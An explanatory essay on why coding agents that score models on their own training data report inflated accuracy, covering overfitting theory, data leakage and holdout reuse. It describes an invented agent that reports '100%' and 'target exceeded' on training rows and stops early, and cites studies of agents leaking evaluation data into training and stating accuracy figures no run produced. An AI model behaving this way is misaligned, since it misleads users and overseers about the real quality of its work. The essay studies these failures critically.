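# When Coding Agents Score Models on Their Own Training Data

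## What happens when a coding agent trains and scores a model

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code over many steps, with little or no human review in between. Users often give these agents past cases with known outcomes and ask for a model that predicts the outcomes of new cases. The agent usually also measures how often the model is right, because the user wants to know and no one else is there to check. If the agent tests the model on the same cases it used to build it, the score can be near perfect even though the model does much worse on new cases.

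Scoring a model on its own training data is a much older mistake than coding agents. *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the user guide for scikit-learn, a popular Python library for predictive models, opens by calling it "a methodological mistake" because a model that only repeated the labels it had already seen would score perfectly and predict nothing useful. When a human analyst does this, a colleague will often ask where the score came from, but an agent working alone may act on it within seconds.

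### An invented run with 1,000 rows

In this made-up example, a user at a phone company gives an agent a table of 1,000 customers. Each row lists a customer's monthly bill, length of contract and calls to support, and whether they cancelled within a year. Half of the customers cancelled. The user asks for a model that predicts cancellations with 95% accuracy.

The agent picks a decision tree, a model that makes a prediction by putting each case through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the customer called support more than three times. The agent sets no limit on the number of questions. It builds the tree from all 1,000 rows, scores it on the same rows and gets 100%. It then writes "target exceeded" and stops.

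Someone at the company then builds the same kind of tree from 800 randomly chosen rows and scores it on the other 200. It gets 156 of them right, or 78%.

The agent's version looks like this, with `X` for the customer descriptions and `y` for the recorded outcomes:

```python
model = DecisionTreeClassifier()
model.fit(X, y)
print(model.score(X, y))            # 1.00
```

The repeat adds a line that divides the table, and passes different rows to the last two calls:

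```python
X_fit, X_held, y_fit, y_held = train_test_split(X, y, test_size=0.2)
model = DecisionTreeClassifier()
model.fit(X_fit, y_fit)
print(model.score(X_held, y_held))  # 0.78
```

The 78% is the second tree's score. The agent's own tree was trained on 200 more rows and might do slightly better on new customers, but it is very unlikely to reach the 95% that the user asked for and now believes they have.

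The invented numbers are a little worse than those from a real example in scikit-learn's documentation. *Post pruning decision trees with cost complexity pruning* builds a tree with default settings on a breast cancer dataset. The tree scores 100% on the rows used to build it and 88% on rows kept aside.

### Labels, fitting, metrics and splits

The recorded outcome in each row is its label. Fitting means adjusting the model until its predictions agree with the labels. To fit a decision tree, according to scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the software tries many possible questions, keeps the one that best separates the labels, and repeats the process inside each of the two resulting groups. It judges the separation by how mixed each group is, often measured by Gini impurity. For two labels, this equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of one label in the group. The phone company's full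 table, half cancelled and half not, has an impurity of 0.5, and a group with only one kind of customer has 0.

By default the library sets no maximum depth, so the tree keeps splitting until every final group is pure, according to the reference page for *DecisionTreeClassifier*. Each of the 1,000 customers then sits in a group whose members all share the same label, and the tree returns the recorded answer for every row. The only exception is when customers have identical descriptions but different outcomes, because no question can separate them. The agent's score of 100% was therefore close to certain before it ran anything, and it would have got the same score from a table whose descriptions had little to do with cancelling.

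A metric is the rule that turns predictions into a number. Accuracy, the metric in this example, is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of predictions. For other metrics lower is better. Whatever the metric, the number depends on which rows go into it, and practitioners divide their labelled data into three parts for that reason:

- The training set holds the examples the software fits the model to. The model's score on these examples is its training score.
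- The validation set stays out of fitting. Developers may score models on it repeatedly to choose between them.
- The test set also stays out of fitting, and out of every choice along the way. It serves for one final measurement, ideally by someone other than the agent.

"Held-out data" covers both validation and test sets. On average, a model's training score is better than its score on new labels, and statisticians call the expected gap "optimism".

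Whether a row is held out depends on how people and programs have used it, not on its file's name. If the phone company scores one tree on its 200 spare rows, those rows are a test set. If it scores twenty trees on them and picks the best, they become a validation set, and the company needs other rows for a final figure. An agent can also undo a split that someone else made. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents on one modelling task, 5 of 312 runs added the labelled evaluation file to their training data. After that, any score those agents computed on the evaluation file was a training score.

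### The loop of editing, measuring and keeping

Most agents train models in a loop. They edit the code, run it, and check the score. If the score improved, they keep the edit; otherwise they undo it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised a minimal version of this loop, called autoresearch, in March 2026.

Three files matter in Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026). The agent may not change the first, which prepares the data and contains the evaluation code. It may change anything in the second, which contains the model and the training procedure. The human writes the third, a page of plain-language instructions. Each experiment trains a small language model for exactly five minutes, so the agent runs about 12 experiments an hour and about 100 in a night. The metric is validation bits per byte, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of validation text, and lower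 is better.

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, wrote out the rules of such a loop for a task on transcripts of Quran recitation:

1. Try one idea per experiment, and save the code before measuring it.
2. Run the fixed scoring script and log the result.
3. Keep the change only if the score improved. Otherwise restore the previous version.
4. Stop when the budget runs out, or after about 15 experiments in a row without improvement.
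5. Between two equally good solutions, prefer the simpler.

The agent undoes most of the changes it tries. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in Karpathy's own run, the agent did 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, they cut training time by 11%. A practitioner writing for O'Reilly tried the same set-up and counted 40 experiments overnight, of which the agent kept nine and discarded 28, while three crashed. Nobody can review hundreds of these small decisions by hand, which is why the pattern is attractive and also why the score matters so much, since it determines every decision.

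Some critics told Karpathy that this was AutoML, the automated search for model designs that large laboratories had run for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because here a language model writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. That seems right, but an agent that can write arbitrary code can also write the code that scores its work, unless someone keeps the scoring where the agent can't change it.

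Autoresearch does put it out of reach, at least by instruction, and takes its score from validation text. The keep-or-discard rule itself requires neither precaution. Karpathy has said that agents can work this way on "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", and a training score is efficient to evaluate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the loop's success to having a single unambiguous number as its signal, validation loss, which either goes down or does not. Training accuracy is just as unambiguous. Askarbekuly and colleagues froze their scoring script but did not use a held-out set until their second study.

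Other versions build the three-way split into the procedure. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) applies an autoresearch-style loop to medical models. Its printed instructions reserve the test set for a separate phase after the last experiment and forbid the agent from stopping before completing a preset number of rounds.

A harness, the software that gives an agent its tools, data, feedback and limits, could have held back 200 rows or supplied a scoring script. The phone company's agent had neither safeguard. It received the whole table, chose which rows to use for the score, and needed only a single number to meet its target, so its loop ended after one turn.

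### Three faults in one run

The agent made three errors. First, it measured accuracy on customers whose outcomes the tree had been trained on, although the user wanted to know about future customers. Second, it reported "target exceeded", which presents that number as accuracy on new cases. Third, it stopped work because of that number, when it could have gone on to build a better model. These errors can occur separately, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the others, even though each led to the next in this run.

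Suppose the agent had written "100% on the rows I fitted, accuracy on new customers not yet measured" and carried on. The report would be true and the agent would not have stopped, but it would still be choosing models by their training scores. If a tree limited to five questions per path scored 84% on the same 1,000 rows, the agent would discard it in favour of the unrestricted tree, even if the limited tree did better on new customers. Computing a training score is only a problem when the agent uses it in place of accuracy on new data. The scikit-learn example with the breast cancer data plots training and test accuracy side by side to show where they diverge.

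Scores on held-out rows can also be misleading. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents that held out randomly chosen time periods claimed scores far above their real ones because neighbouring periods were nearly identical.

A report can be wrong without a faulty measurement. The agent could score the tree properly, see 78%, and still put the 100% in its summary. It could also report a number that no code produced. *DSAEval* (2026), an evaluation of data science agents, lists this among its four main kinds of failure. The agents confidently gave accuracy values, settings or whole model configurations that never came from a successful run. This finding comes from a manual reading of selected failures, so it shows that the behaviour occurs but not how common it is.

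Agents also stop too early without a misleadingly high score to prompt them. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. The agents could not see the test labels, and the tool for checking a submission confirmed its format without giving a score. They were told to keep improving their results for the full 24 hours. In two of the three harnesses they tended to finish early, sometimes within the first few minutes. The third harness kept prompting the model to improve its score until time ran out or the model had produced 500 candidate solutions. The models are now two years old, and newer ones may well be more persistent, but the result is enough to show that stopping early is a separate problem from measuring badly.

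*K-Bench* (2026), which grades agents on real requests from scientists, makes similar distinctions. Its judges can tag a run for premature completion, fabricated results, statistical malpractice or any combination of these. The tags only loosely match the three faults. The phone company's agent did compute its 100%, so "fabricated" would be the wrong tag for its report.

The three faults don't show what the agent was trying to do, because a careless agent and one that wanted a high score by any means could both have written the same three lines of code and the same message.

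### No error message

The agent's script runs without errors and prints a score of 1.0. Both `fit` and `score` accept any table of the right shape. The library does not check whether the rows passed to `score` were also passed to `fit`, and there is no reason for it to, since people often compute training scores for legitimate purposes.

This matters because agents depend heavily on error messages to find their mistakes. The medical instructions mentioned above include a step for crashes, in which the agent should read the last 50 lines of the log, look for the error and attempt a repair. This step applies only when the log contains no score, so a wrong score never triggers it.

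Such a fault can go unnoticed for hours, as it did in the practitioner's overnight run for O'Reilly. A linter, a program that tidies code automatically, changed a training setting from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved its file. The agent checked its saved versions, which looked correct, and kept proposing experiments for about four hours. Each run produced a plausible number, with "no crash, no error, no alert". The practitioner noticed only because the scores had stopped improving, and then read the logs. The agent in the 1,000-row run stops at its first score, so there is no series of scores in which to notice a stall.

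The phone company's fault is easy to find in the script, where the same `X` and `y` go into both calls. Other faults are harder to find. *AdaPRA* (2026), a system in which one agent reviews another's data science work, tells the reviewer that the most dangerous failures don't show up in the code or in the validation score the working agent reports. It tells the reviewer to treat that score as "a claim, not evidence" and to run its own tests.

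## Why a score on the training data is too high

Most models memorise less than the unrestricted tree in the 1,000-row example, but their training scores are still too high on average. For simple models, statisticians can calculate by how much and explain why in a few lines of algebra.

### Apparent error and true error

Statisticians usually work with error, where lower is better, so a flattering training score shows up as an error that is too low. They call a model's error on its own training examples the apparent error. Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, also call it the resubstitution rate. Suppose there are *n* training examples, with labels *y*ᵢ and predictions *ŷ*ᵢ. Then

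apparent error = (number of examples where *ŷ*ᵢ ≠ *y*ᵢ) / *n*

When the labels are quantities, such as a customer's bill, the usual measure is the average of (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)².

The true error is the finished model's expected error on a new case from the same source. Computing it exactly would require every possible future case, so analysts estimate it, usually from held-out data.

In *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule* (1983), the statistician Bradley Efron defined optimism as a model's true error (its error rate on new cases) minus its apparent error (its error rate on the training cases). He measured it in simulations with very small training sets. With 14 training cases and two predictors, the gap averaged 9.6 percentage points. With 20 cases, it was 5.9 points. In the worst of the five set-ups, which had 14 cases and five predictors, the model misclassified about 7% of its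 training cases and 25% of new ones.

These are averages, and a single training score can be accurate by luck. A later simulation in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (Efron, 1986) drew 100 datasets of 20 cases each. The apparent error averaged 25% and the true error 34%, but the apparent error was lower in only about 80 of the 100 datasets. An analyst with one dataset can't tell from the training score whether it is too high.

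### The optimism formula

Efron's 1986 paper also gives a general formula for the expected gap, based on a thought experiment. The same 1,000 customers, with the same descriptions, live through the year again with different luck, and each gets a fresh label *y*ᵢ′. The gap is how much worse the model, still fitted to the old labels, does on the fresh ones.

1. For one customer, expand the two squared errors and subtract: (*y*ᵢ′ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² − (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² = *y*ᵢ′² − *y*ᵢ² + 2*ŷ*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ′).
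2. Average over many repetitions of the whole process, writing E for the average. Old and fresh labels have the same distribution, so *y*ᵢ′² and *y*ᵢ² cancel. This leaves 2(E[*ŷ*ᵢ*y*ᵢ] − E[*ŷ*ᵢ*y*ᵢ′]).
3. The fresh label played no part in the fitting, so it is independent of the prediction, and E[*ŷ*ᵢ*y*ᵢ′] equals E[*ŷ*ᵢ] × E[*y*ᵢ].
4. The remainder, E[*ŷ*ᵢ*y*ᵢ] − E[*ŷ*ᵢ]E[*y*ᵢ], is the definition of the covariance between a prediction and its own label. Averaging over all *n* examples gives

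optimism = (2/*n*) × Σ Cov(*ŷ*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a customer's recorded bill was unusually high because of one month abroad. If fitting raises the prediction for that customer, the prediction lands closer to the recorded bill, and the training error falls. But the month abroad was chance, so in the repeated year the bill is back to normal and the prediction is still too high. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, call the covariances "self-influence terms". The more each label moves its own prediction, the more the training score overstates how well the model predicts new data.

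*Degrees of freedom in (statistical) learning*, a set of notes for the University of Michigan course DATASCI 415, points out that the result holds for any prediction rule and any noise that averages zero. The result also applies to accuracy. If the labels and predictions are all 0 or 1, the squared error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average squared error is the share of wrong answers.

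The derivation holds even when the code has no bugs and the analyst is careful. The model's predictions are close to the training labels because, as Efron put it, that "is what fitting means".

### Linear regression with 50 parameters

In ordinary linear regression, each prediction is a weighted sum of all the training labels, including its own. If the label noise has variance σ², the covariance between a prediction and its own label is σ² times the weight on that label. Across the *n* training examples, these weights add up to *p*, the number of parameters, so the optimism is 2σ²*p*/*n*.

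With 100 rows, 50 parameters and noise variance 1, the average own-label weight is 0.5, so about half of the random error in each label ends up in its own prediction. The optimism is 2 × 1 × 50/100 = 1. If the true relationship is linear, the expected training error is 0.5 and the expected error on fresh labels at the same inputs is 1.5.

Because the labels are noisy, even someone who knew the true relationship exactly would have an expected error of 1 on either set of labels. The training error of 0.5 is lower than that.

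The thought experiment also makes prediction too easy because it reuses the old inputs, while the phone company's future customers will have new descriptions. Rosset and Tibshirani calculated how much new inputs add to the expected error when inputs follow a normal distribution. In this example, the addition raises the expected error to about 2.02, four times the training error. They also proved that for ordinary linear regression, the expected error is never lower on new inputs than on the old ones. They found an exception in ridge regression, which deliberately shrinks the parameters, when the shrinking is heavy.

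### A classifier trained on coin flips

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training example most similar to the one it is given and copies its label. Suppose the labels are coin flips, unrelated to the features. When the classifier is tested on a training example, the most similar example is that example itself, so it copies the correct label and gets 100%. On new examples it gets 50%, as any method must. Efron and Tibshirani credit this illustration to Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone, who suggested it in 1984.

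The formula gives the same answer. Every prediction equals its own label, so the covariance is the variance of a coin flip, which is 1/4. The optimism is twice that, or 1/2, and adding it to the training error of 0 gives a true error of 50%.

Efron and Tibshirani used this example to criticize an estimate that Efron had proposed in 1983. The estimate was a weighted average of the training error, with a weight of 36.8%, and the error on cases left out of the fitting. With coin-flip labels, the error on the left-out cases is correctly 50%, but the weighted average is 31.6%. The training error makes a useless model look as if it had learned something, even though it has the smaller weight.

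The phone company's tree also copies labels, though its data presumably contain some real signal. If a customer's true chance of cancelling is *p*, the tree's expected error on a fresh outcome for that customer is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of the label and equal to the Gini impurity. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that every customer had either a one-in-eight or a seven-in-eight chance of cancelling. The tree would then be wrong on 2 × 1/8 × 7/8, or about 22%, of fresh outcomes, which matches its 78% accuracy on the 200 spare rows. Even a model that used every customer's true chance would be right only 87.5% of the time. No model could therefore have reached the 95% target from these descriptions, and the tree's 100% score on its training data gave no sign of this limit.

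### Neural networks and random labels

Nearest-neighbour classifiers and unrestricted trees memorise by design. Neural networks with far more parameters than training examples often did well on new data, so in 2016 many researchers still hoped that they were different. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), using CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They replaced every training label with a random one and retrained the same networks with the same settings.

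The networks fitted the random labels almost as easily as the real ones. Training took longer only by a small constant factor. The results below come from runs without the usual precautions against overfitting:

| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| Plain fully connected network | true | 100% | 52.39% |
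| Inception | random | 100% | 9.78% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. All four networks have the same training score, so it can't be used to tell which one is useful. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network also reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million random labels. When the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the training score stayed perfect, but the test error rose steadily with the share of randomised labels.

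In the ten years since the experiment, later work has mostly tried to explain the first row of the table, where a network that fits its training data perfectly still gets 86% on new photographs. Under classical theory, training error is a reliable guide to error on new data when the model is too limited to fit arbitrary labels. These networks can fit arbitrary labels, so the theory gives no guarantee about them, yet they do well on real data.

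Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, review research on benign interpolation, in which a model fits its training data perfectly and still predicts new data well. One influential finding is "double descent". As a model grows, its test error first falls, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. If the model grows further, the error can fall again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Some researchers dispute this for simpler methods such as trees, saying the second descent disappears when model size is measured properly. The cause is also unsettled. Many explanations rely on the idea that training favours "simple" solutions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects that kind of simplicity to good results on new data.

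So a model with a perfect training score may still be good, but that score is the wrong number to report. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that if noisy labels would make even the best possible model wrong on a fraction *q* of new cases, then a model with zero training error has a true error of at least *q*. More data will not close this gap. An agent could build an excellent network and be right to keep it, but still overstate its accuracy by reporting the 100% it scored on the training data.

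*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Olmo3-7B, a language model, repeatedly on the same worked solutions. The training loss approached zero and the loss on held-out solutions rose substantially, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but accuracy on separate reasoning benchmarks improved. This may be partly because the models learned to finish their answers. They finished only 24% after one pass over the data and about 89% after 32 passes. In this case the training loss improved along with benchmark accuracy, while the held-out loss got worse. But predicting the exact text of a worked solution is a different task from getting the answer right, so a training loss near zero didn't show how many benchmark questions the model would solve.

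### Few parameters and many rows

The gap is sometimes too small to matter. Efron opens the 1986 paper with a football player's 100 field goal attempts and a two-parameter model that predicts success from distance. The model mispredicts 31 of the 100 kicks, and the estimated optimism is 1.2 percentage points. When the same model is fitted to 20 of those kicks, it mispredicts 8 of them, and the estimated optimism rises to 6.6 points.

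For linear regression the formulas show how quickly the problem shrinks. These figures keep the 50 parameters and the noise variance of 1 from the earlier example:

| Rows | Training error | Error on fresh labels, same inputs | Error on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.9995 | 1.0005 | 1.0005 |

With 100,000 rows an agent could report the training error of this regression and mislead nobody, provided that new cases resemble the old ones.

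That reasoning depends on counting parameters correctly, which is harder than it looks when an agent builds the model. The covariance in the formula applies to the whole procedure that turns labels into predictions. If an agent tries 500 combinations of inputs and keeps the two-parameter model with the lowest training error, the labels also influence the predictions through that choice, so counting only two parameters understates the optimism. The football model doesn't have this problem because its form did not come from a search.

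### Training that sees each example once

Large language models often train on each piece of text only once. At each step, the software measures how well the model predicts a batch of text before using that batch to adjust the model. Although this measurement is logged as training loss, the batch has not yet influenced the model, so the covariance and the optimism are both zero.

*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) analyses rolling validation, where a model fitted to the first *i* cases predicts case *i* + 1. In practice, a loss computed on cases the model has not yet been fitted to can closely match the validation loss, even if those cases are later used for training. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) smoothed the training loss of its language models over neighbouring steps and found that it matched the validation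 loss to roughly the validation loss's sampling error.

The exception no longer holds once a model trains on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that earlier researchers had used training loss as their main measure, and calls it "a bad metric" when models see data repeatedly. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained small language models for many passes over the same 10 to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Validation loss reached its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while training loss kept falling, so training loss alone would not have shown when to stop.

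Scoring a model on each example before updating on it can also give a score that is too low or too high. The running average includes mistakes the model made before it had learned much. According to *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data* (2020), such scores tend to be lower than those from a separate held-out set. But they can be too high for a model that will stop learning. In *Conditional Probability Tree Estimation Analysis and Algorithms* (2014), the two kinds of score were similar on news articles, but on web advertising data every method did much worse once learning was switched off, because many labels appeared only in the test set.

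None of this helps the phone company's agent, because by the time it scored its tree every label had already had its effect.

### What a training score can show

Training scores are usually too high, so a low one is informative. If a model gets only 55% of the phone company's training rows right, we have little reason to expect 95% on new customers. The model is probably underfitting, meaning it is too limited, or has not trained long enough, to capture the patterns in the data. There may also be a bug. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, course notes from the University of Edinburgh, recommends comparing the model with one that always predicts the same value. A model that can't beat this baseline on its own training data probably has an error in its code.

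A training score is also useful for comparison with a validation score. If the training score is good and the validation score is poor, the model may be overfitting, and a simpler one might do better. If the two are similar, the notes suggest trying a more complex model. They warn against choosing the model with the smallest gap, because the validation score is the guide to performance on new cases. For example, in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), when language models saw each portion of text several times in a row, the gap between their loss on seen and unseen text almost vanished, but the loss on unseen text went up.

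For simple models, an analyst can correct the training error by adding the optimism back. In linear regression this means adding 2σ²*p*/*n*, which the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1973. The analyst has to know or estimate the noise variance σ², and needs a further correction for new inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani's version of that further correction did very well in their tests when the true relationship was linear and very poorly when it wasn't. If a model copies its labels, its training error is zero whatever the data, so the whole estimate would have to come from the correction.

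The training score cannot be used to choose between a simple model and a more flexible one. The Edinburgh notes point out that a linear regression always does at least as well on the training data as a constant prediction, even when the data are pure noise, because setting its other parameters to zero turns it into the constant. The same holds whenever one model contains another as a special case. In the notes' example, the training error of polynomial curves fell with each increase in flexibility, up to the ninth order, but the fifth-order curve had the lowest validation error.

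## What a held-out score measures and how it can be spoiled

Correcting a training score with a formula works only for simple models, and an agent can write any kind of model. Held-out scoring works for all of them, because it needs only the model's predictions and the true labels. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, writes that machine learning "turns on one simple trick", which is to split the data into training and test sets. The argument for the split is short:

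1. The user wants to know how often the model will be right on new cases.
2. The held-out rows are a random sample of such cases.
3. The labels of the held-out rows had no influence on the model.
4. So the model is as likely to be right on a held-out row as on a new case, and its average score on held-out rows is an unbiased estimate of the accuracy the user wants.

An unbiased estimate is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but correct on average. A held-out label had no effect on its own prediction, so the covariance in the optimism formula is zero. The conclusion holds for any model the agent builds, whether a tree, a neural network or something else, but each premise is open to objection.

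### Changing customers and missing rows

The phone company's future customers may not resemble last year's. If a competitor cuts its prices, for example, 200 random rows from last year only measure how well the model would have done last year. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* calls the assumption of an unchanging source a big one that is usually wrong. The usual response is to split by date, so that the validation rows come after all the training rows and the test rows come after those. The test score will probably be lower than the validation score, and the drop gives some idea of how fast the model goes out of date. No split can measure a change that hasn't happened yet, but that is no reason to go back to the training score, which has the same problem.

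Another objection is that holding rows out makes the model worse by leaving it fewer examples to learn from. The company could score the tree built from 800 rows, then refit on all the rows and report the first tree's 78% as a slightly cautious estimate. The Edinburgh notes say their author would try this in a competition but usually avoids retraining on validation data in research. A refitted neural network can end up with a worse solution, and no held-out data would be left to detect it.

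Cross-validation is the more thorough reply. For the 1,000 customers it could go like this:

1. Divide the table at random into five parts of 200 rows.
2. Fit a tree to four of the parts and score it on the fifth.
3. Repeat until each part has served once as the held-out part.
4. Average the five scores.

Every row now helps to fit four trees and to test one that never saw it. This takes five fits, and the error of the resulting score is hard to calculate because any two of the five training sets share 600 of their 800 rows. If the agent also uses the average score to pick among ten tree depths, the winner's average is no longer an unbiased measurement, and the agent needs to choose the depth with a second cross-validation inside each training set. With five parts at both levels, that means 250 fits for the choices and five more for the final scores. The Edinburgh notes call careful cross-validation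 "a confusing and costly mess" and advise beginners to find a problem with more data.

### How far off 78% could be

An unbiased score can still miss a model's true accuracy by several points. If the true accuracy is *p*, the score on *n* independent held-out rows has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 78% on 200 rows, this is √(0.78 × 0.22/200), or 2.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 5.7 points either side, so the tree's true accuracy is probably between 72% and 84%. This range is wide, but it excludes the 95% accuracy that the user asked for.

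The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, so the company would need about 6,600 held-out customers, several times more than it has, to get the interval down to one point either side.

Comparing two models takes fewer rows if both are scored on the same ones. Suppose two trees differ on only 10 of the 200 rows, with one right and the other wrong on each. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about 1.6 points, compared with 4.1 if each tree were scored on its own 200 rows. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on competition leaderboards, uses a paired test because competing models tend to fail on the same cases.

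The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the random choice of held-out rows. If information about the answers has leaked into the model, the formula gives an equally narrow interval around the wrong number.

### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sorted the errors they found in published research into eight types. The first is to have no test set at all, which they call "a textbook example of overfitting". The examples here are invented:

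| Type of leakage | Example at the phone company |
|---|---|
| No test set | The agent scores the tree on the 1,000 rows it fitted. |
| Preprocessing before the split | The agent fills in missing bills with an average over all 1,000 rows, then splits the table. |
| Choosing features before the split | The agent keeps the ten columns that best predict cancelling in the whole table, then splits it. |
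| Duplicates | An export error lists some customers twice, and the copies land on both sides. |
| Illegitimate features | One column records a final bill, which the company sends only after a cancellation. |
| Temporal leakage | The model trains on customers from 2025 and the test rows come from 2024. |
| Dependence between the two sides | Two phones on one family contract tend to cancel together, and one is in each set. |
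| Sampling bias in the test set | Someone removes the customers whose status was unclear, who are the hardest to predict. |

Having neighbouring dates on both sides of a split is the same kind of problem as the family contracts, and it misled the financial-data agents mentioned earlier.

Some of these problems are easy to prevent. An agent can split the table first, calculate averages from the training rows alone, and keep each family on one side of the split. Software can also search for exact duplicates. Illegitimate features are harder to prevent because they can be present even when the code is correct and the split is clean. Someone has to know when and why the company fills in each column. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that predicted high blood pressure and included the use of blood pressure drugs among its inputs.

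Trained researchers also make the agent's mistake of scoring a model on its own training data, and peer reviewers have missed it. Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024, when they last updated its table. 41 reviews identified these papers, and 14 of those reviews list a missing train-test split among the errors. One of the 14 found this error in all 15 papers on family relations that it examined.

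The count is not an error rate, because the reviews come from fields where somebody had gone looking for errors. It is probably too low, since most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code. In Kapoor and Narayanan's own study of civil war prediction, complex models seemed to beat logistic regression, a decades-old method, in four published papers. After Kapoor and Narayanan removed the leakage, the complex models did not perform substantively better. Nobody could have found those errors by reading the papers, which is a reason to be wary of relying on an agent's written summary.

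In a modelling competition, an impartial organiser withholds the test labels, so entrants can't make most of these errors with the final test set. The researchers in these reviews usually had access to the whole dataset while they worked, as the phone company's agent did.

### The best of 100 candidates

Choosing between models on the same held-out rows also lets the labels influence the result, even when the split is clean and no model trains on those rows.

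Suppose an agent builds 100 different models for the phone company, each with a true accuracy of exactly 78%, and scores them all on the same 200 rows. If their mistakes are independent, the scores scatter around 78% with a standard error of 2.9 points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.5 standard errors above the mean, or about 7 points here. The agent would therefore pick a model that appears to be about 85% accurate but is no better than the other 99.

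Each of the 100 scores was unbiased, but the agent introduces a bias when it keeps the highest-scoring candidate and reports that score. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 4.5 points for ten to 9.5 points for 1,000. For *k* candidates fixed in advance and *n* held-out rows, the largest error is on the order of √((log *k*)/*n*). Scoring the chosen candidate on a separate test set removes the selection bias.

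People who understand these risks can still make this mistake. The Edinburgh notes describe Greg Park, a Kaggle competitor who understood cross-validation and the dangers of overfitting. Park reached second place on the public leaderboard by adjusting a model in response to its scores there. When Kaggle ranked the entries again on a second test set, Park's entry fell below one of the organisers' baselines.

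### When each score guides the next attempt

All 100 candidates were fixed before the agent saw a score. In a real loop, the agent reads each score before deciding what to try next. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that once a team changes its model because of a held-out score, the model depends on the held-out data, and the argument that the estimate is unbiased no longer applies.

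The damage can be much greater than from picking a winner. Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a leaderboard that needs no model:

1. Submit *k* lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each row, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

A list that scores above 50% by luck agrees with the true labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. For 200 balanced labels and 100 lists, the best single list would score about 59% and the majority vote about 65%. With 1,000 lists, these scores would rise to about 61% and roughly 90%. All of them would score 50% on new customers. Blum and Hardt prove that the vote's false advantage grows as √(*k*/*n*), so the number of attempts matters far more than it does for candidates fixed in advance.

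Ordinary analysis can have a similar effect by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst with 20,000 rows of data, each containing 10,000 random numbers and a coin-flip label. Half of the rows were for training and half were held out. The analyst kept a column only if its correlation with the label was strong enough in both halves and had the same sign, then combined the 500 best columns into one classifier. It scored over 63% on both halves, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

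Using the same held-out rows to choose the columns and to test the result can spoil the score, even though checking every column against held-out data looks like good practice. With 10,000 held-out rows, the standard error is only half a point, so 63% would also have looked very reliable. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same rows for both steps.

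### Why reuse often does less harm

Competitions and benchmarks have reused held-out data this way for years, and the worst case has mostly not happened. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Cases like Greg Park's fall seem to be less typical than the theory suggests.

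Part of the explanation is that candidate models resemble each other. If two models make the same mistakes, a lucky set of held-out rows raises both scores, so trying the second model adds little chance of a lucky result. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, examined 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Candidates from an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10 matched in this way on more than 97% of images.

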